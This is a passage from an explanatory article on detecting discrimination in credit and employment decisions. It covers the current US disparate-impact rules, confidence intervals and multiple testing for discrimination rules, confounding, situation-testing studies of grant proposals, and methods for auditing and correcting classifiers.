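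The office's main concern is that a threshold gives employers a reason to make decisions by race in order to meet it. Its leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court held that New Haven, Connecticut, violated Title VII by discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better than others. Former equal employment officials dispute the new opinion. According to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated Title VII's bans on intentional discrimination and disparate impact as compatible, and that the office relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. The opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind the courts, and workers can still sue for disparate impact under the statute.

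The guidelines were still in effect when the office issued its opinion. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December. Rescission by the EEOC would not determine how other agencies use the guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, removed references to them from its own regulations after the June opinion. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, notes that the government has renewed its approval of the guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 30, 2029. Employers therefore still have to collect the counts needed to calculate the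 ratio.

Credit has its own statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. Its regulations long included an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice with unequal effects, but had no equivalent of the 80% threshold. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a final rule of April 22, 2026. The bureau argues that the statute lacks the language about effects that courts have found in other anti-discrimination laws. Earlier regulators had relied on the statute's legislative history, including a 1976 report in which a Senate committee invited courts and agencies to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute permits disparate-impact claims, although it held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does.

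Under the new credit rule, which took effect on July 21, 2026, the 40% and 20% denial rates for car loans would no longer be enough for an effects-test case, even if the lender could not justify its practice. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations have sued the CFPB, arguing that the statute permits disparate-impact claims. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the groups did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and the last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027.

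## Statistical tests, confounding and the repair of classifiers

A gap in denial rates may be due to chance, especially in a small context. Suppose five older women and 15 other people apply for car loans, and the lender denies five of the 20 at random. Older women will receive at least two of the denials 37% of the time. The selection lift will then be 2.0 or more, even though the lender ignored age and sex.

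US judges tend to be cautious about such figures. In a preliminary analysis reported in the National Academies' *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), Nelson and Bennett examined 178 federal court opinions from 2000 to 2002 that mentioned statistics on racial discrimination in employment. They found courts reluctant to reject the hypothesis of no discrimination, and got similar results for 124 opinions from 1980 to 1982.

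### Intervals for the car loans

In the abstract of the 2009 paper, Pedreschi and colleagues write that they assess significance with established methods of statistical inference for proportions. In a 2013 chapter, *The Discovery of Discrimination*, they add that the paper covers confidence intervals and tests, and extends α-protection to account for significance. The intervals below illustrate a standard method on the invented car loans and do not come from the paper.

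To calculate an interval for the selection lift, an analyst takes its natural logarithm and works out the standard error, a measure of how far chance could move it:

standard error = √(1/20 − 1/50 + 1/30 − 1/150) = 0.238

The first two fractions come from the 20 denials among 50 older women, and the last two come from the 30 denials among 150 other applicants. The analyst then takes the logarithm of 2.0 plus and minus 1.96 standard errors and converts the results back to ratios, which gives a range of 1.25 to 3.19. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true ratio, which is the ratio the lender's usual practice would produce in the long run.

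| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval, 200 applicants | 95% interval, 20 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection lift | 2.0 | 1.25 to 3.19 | 0.46 to 8.7 |
| Odds lift | 2.67 | 1.33 to 5.33 | 0.30 to 23.9 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.35 | −0.27 to 0.67 |
| Selection-rate ratio | 0.75 | 0.59 to 0.95 | 0.35 to 1.60 |

With 200 applicants, the whole interval for the selection lift is above 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the interval for the selection-rate ratio includes 0.80, so the lender's usual practice might pass the four-fifths rule even though its figure of 0.75 fails. With a tenth of the records and the same denial rates, older women could be anywhere from less than half to almost nine times as likely as others to be denied. These limits are rough, because the method is unreliable for counts as low as two or three.

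One way to combine significance with α-protection is to require the lower end of the confidence interval to reach α. The car loans' selection lift of 2.0 is above α values of both 1.2 and 1.8, but under this stricter test the loans would be α-discriminatory only at 1.2.

A significance test measures how unlikely a gap would be under equal treatment, not how large the gap is. In the 2013 chapter, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini warn that ranking rules by significance puts mild discrimination in a large population above much more severe discrimination in a small community. If a lender denied 22% of 10,000 women and 20% of 10,000 men, the selection lift would be only 1.1, but chance would produce a gap at least that large only about once in 2,000 times. For the older women's car loans, the corresponding figure is about once in 200. Žliobaitė warns that a non-significant result does not prove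 equal treatment.

*Statistical evidence of discrimination*, an article on jury selection and employment cases, goes further. It argues that the classical hypothesis test, which the US Supreme Court has used, is the wrong way to decide whether a particular defendant discriminated. It recommends showing courts intervals or p-values instead. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal.)

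### Testing a million rules

A test at the 5% level wrongly flags about one in 20 comparisons in which there is no real difference. An auditor checking a single suspicion can accept that risk, but a program that checks every rule it finds will produce many false alarms. Ruggieri and colleagues extracted 1.45 million rules about protected groups from the German credit data. If none of them reflected a real difference, a 5% test would still flag about 72,500.

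The rule about the two older savers, which has an extended lift of 9, shows how misleading a single test can be. Two people chosen at random from the 18 savers would be the two in the bad credit class one time in 153, so the rule easily passes a test at the 5% level. But a search through millions of rules would turn up thousands of equally unlikely patterns by chance.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 1.45 million rules, a gap would pass only if chance would produce it at most once in 29 million times. The car loans would fail this test, although they would pass if there were 800 applicants with the same denial rates. The two savers could never pass, because no pattern involving two people out of 18 can be less likely than one in 153. A correction strict enough to remove the false alarms therefore also makes discrimination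 against very small groups impossible to detect.

Another approach is to search for rules in one half of the file and test them on the other half, so that a rule found by chance isn't tested on the same records that produced it. This works better for a bank with a million records than for the German file, where each half would contain only 500 people.

Neither the abstract of the 2009 paper nor its authors' later descriptions of it mention a correction for the number of rules.

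### When the groups differ in other ways

A gap too large to be due to chance may still have an innocent explanation. Suppose the lender looks only at income, and denies 60% of low-income car loan applicants and 10% of the rest. If 30 of the 50 older women have low incomes, but only 30 of the 150 other applicants do, the result is exactly the gap in the running example.

| | Older women denied | Everyone else denied |
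|---|---|---|
| Low income | 18 of 30 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Higher income | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| All car loan applicants | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |

Income is a confounder here, a factor linked to both the group and the decision. In *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation* (2013), Ruggieri and Turini, writing with Romei, describe confounding as the main limitation of the rule-based approach. They write that p1 and p2 mix decisions about people who may differ greatly in characteristics that can lawfully affect the outcome. Analysts then have to sort through too many rules to remove the gaps that have an explanation.

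A narrower context removes some confounders. If the program compares older women only with other low-income applicants for car loans, it will find a selection lift of 1. The 2013 chapter gives a real example, the university admissions that Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell studied in 1975. A university as a whole can appear to disadvantage women even if no department does, for instance because more women apply to the departments that reject most applicants. If the departments make the decisions, the relevant rules are those about individual departments. But each extra condition leaves fewer people to compare, which makes chance more of a problem again.

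Pedreschi and colleagues also let the accused party rebut one rule with another. In their example, an employer rejects a high proportion of women but argues that it is rejecting people who cannot drive a truck, a genuine requirement of the job. The defence succeeds if nearly all the women in the context lack this skill and the employer rejects people without it at least as often as it rejects the women.

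*Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) relaxed both conditions. The analyst chooses a number q, such as 0.8. At least that share of the protected group must meet the neutral condition, and the denial rate for everyone who meets it must be at least q times the protected group's denial rate. For the vast majority of discriminatory rules in the German data, Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini found a neutral rule that satisfied these conditions. They concluded that prima facie evidence of discrimination is extremely difficult to establish.

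That conclusion is too favourable to the bank if every neutral rule counts as a defence. Neighbourhood is a formally neutral criterion, but a lender can use it for redlining. The test can also be too harsh. In the car loan example, income explains the whole gap, but only 60% of the older women have low incomes, so the lender could not use this defence when q is 0.8.

### Matching similar people

In 2011, Luong, Ruggieri and Turini proposed comparing each person with similar people instead of comparing whole groups. They borrowed the idea from situation testing, in which researchers send out pairs of applicants who appear equally qualified but differ in, say, race or sex. For every member of the protected group who received a bad decision, the program finds the k most similar people in the group and the k most similar outside it. If the denial rate in the first set exceeds the rate in the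 second by more than a chosen threshold, the program labels the person as discriminated against.

Romei and colleagues applied this method to 3,790 research proposals that young scientists submitted to an Italian government fund in 2008. The fund had two programs, one for researchers without tenure and one for those with it. In the tenured program, peer reviewers passed 31 of 792 proposals led by women (3.9%) and 100 of 1,194 led by men (8.4%). Almost all proposals failed, so the selection lift was only 1.05, but the selection-rate ratio was 0.46.

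The researchers first used logistic regression to estimate the effect of gender, holding constant other recorded factors such as age, number of publications, costs and research area. In the tenured program, a woman's odds of passing were 0.42 times those of a comparable man, a difference significant at the 99% level. In the other program, her odds were 0.72 times a comparable man's, but the difference was not significant.

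Regression gave one estimate for each program, so the researchers used matching to find where the gap was concentrated. They compared each rejected proposal by a woman with eight similar proposals by women and eight by men, and set the threshold at 10 percentage points. The method labelled 26% of the rejected women in the untenured program as discriminated against, and 38% of those in the tenured program.

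These labels are weak evidence about individuals. With eight proposals on each side, the denial rates can differ only by multiples of 12.5 percentage points, so one extra success among the men is enough for a label. If reviewers had passed proposals at random at each program's average rate, the method would still have labelled roughly 21% and 28% of the rejected women.

The researchers then trained classifiers to describe the labelled proposals, selected four contexts from the results and tested each with a form of logistic regression suited to small samples. The last column below, which is not from their study, gives the probability that women would have had so few of the successes in each context if the reviewers had distributed the successes at random.

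| Context | Women who passed | Men who passed | Significance in the regression | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences, costly young staff, leader with few publications and many co-authors | 0 of 25 | 2 of 8 | 90% level | 5% |
| Chemistry, large budget, leader aged 35 or under | 0 of 11 | 2 of 9 | 95% level | 19% |
| High spending on both young and senior researchers | 0 of 14 | 4 of 16 | Not significant | 7% |
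| Leader aged 32 or under, at least €310,000 requested | 1 of 70 | 16 of 131 | 99% level | 0.5% |

The evidence is strongest in the last context. The chemistry result is much less convincing than its 95% level suggests, because the regression had to separate gender from several other factors using 20 proposals, only two of which passed. In the third context, Romei and colleagues noticed that women tended to budget relatively more for senior researchers, while the fund wanted applicants to hire young ones. They thought this might be a legitimate reason for the lower scores.

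Testing four contexts instead of a million greatly reduces the number of false alarms. However, the researchers used the same proposals to find and test the contexts, and chose them partly for their high odds ratios, so the significance levels overstate the evidence. A new round of applications would provide a fairer test.

Matching and regression can adjust only for what the file records. Romei and colleagues did not look for discrimination in the second stage of the competition, a panel interview, partly because the data contained nothing about how well applicants spoke or answered questions. Adjusting for too much can hide discrimination, as in the earlier example of a bank that steers older women towards short loans.

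*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) addresses part of this problem with a causal model, which estimates what a person's other attributes would have been if that person had belonged to a different group. The method then compares people similar to the actual person with people similar to this hypothetical one. In the paper's experiments, the method detected fewer cases when it required a gap of more than five percentage points. The results therefore still depend heavily on the threshold the analyst chooses, and they also depend on whether the causal model is right.

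### Auditing and correcting a classifier

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini also applied their measures to classifiers trained on biased decisions. Such classifiers can make the gap between groups much wider. Suppose a lender denied 55% of one group and 45% of another. A classifier that predicts the most common past decision for each group will deny everyone in the first and no one in the second, widening the gap from 10 percentage points to 100. An auditor can detect this by replacing the recorded decisions with the classifier's predictions and recalculating the measures.

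Ruggieri and colleagues describe three ways to prevent a classifier from discriminating: change the training data, the learning algorithm or the finished model. In the 2009 paper, Pedreschi and colleagues take the third approach. They correct the confidence of the discriminatory rules in CPAR, a rule-based classifier that Yin and Han introduced in 2003, and test the method on the German credit data.

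In the running example, the confidence of the rule about older women's car loans would have to fall from 0.40 to below 0.30 to bring its extended lift below an α of 1.2. To bring its selection lift below the same threshold, the confidence would have to fall below 0.24. Neither correction would affect redlining, because a redlining rule mentions only the neighbourhood.

The loss of accuracy is also hard to interpret. Analysts usually measure accuracy by checking how often a classifier reproduces the decisions in the file. If the lender wrongly denied an older woman a loan and the corrected classifier grants it, this counts as an error. Some loss of measured accuracy may therefore mean that the repair is working. Records of who repaid their loans would be a better test, but a lender has no such records for the people it turned away.

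### A classifier that can decline to decide

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) offers an alternative to changing the rules. Its classifier, IFAC, can withhold a prediction and pass the case to a person when the prediction is uncertain, or when discriminatory rules and situation testing suggest that it is unfair. In the researchers' experiments, this reduced the differences between demographic groups in error rates and positive decision rates among the cases IFAC decided itself.

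IFAC selects its discriminatory rules with a version of selection lift that is a difference, p1 − p2, instead of a ratio. A rule qualifies only if

confidence − (p1 − p2) < 0.5

The confidence of a rule about denial is p1, so the left-hand side is p2. The condition therefore means that fewer than half of the comparable people outside the group were denied.

Suppose two lenders each deny a protected group at a rate 30 percentage points higher than everyone else. The first denies 70% of the group and 40% of everyone else. Most people outside the group get the loan, so the rule qualifies and IFAC can use it to question a denial. The second lender denies 90% and 60%, as in the earlier example of business loans. Members of the protected group are only a quarter as likely as others to get a loan from this lender, but the rule does not qualify because most people outside the group are denied too.
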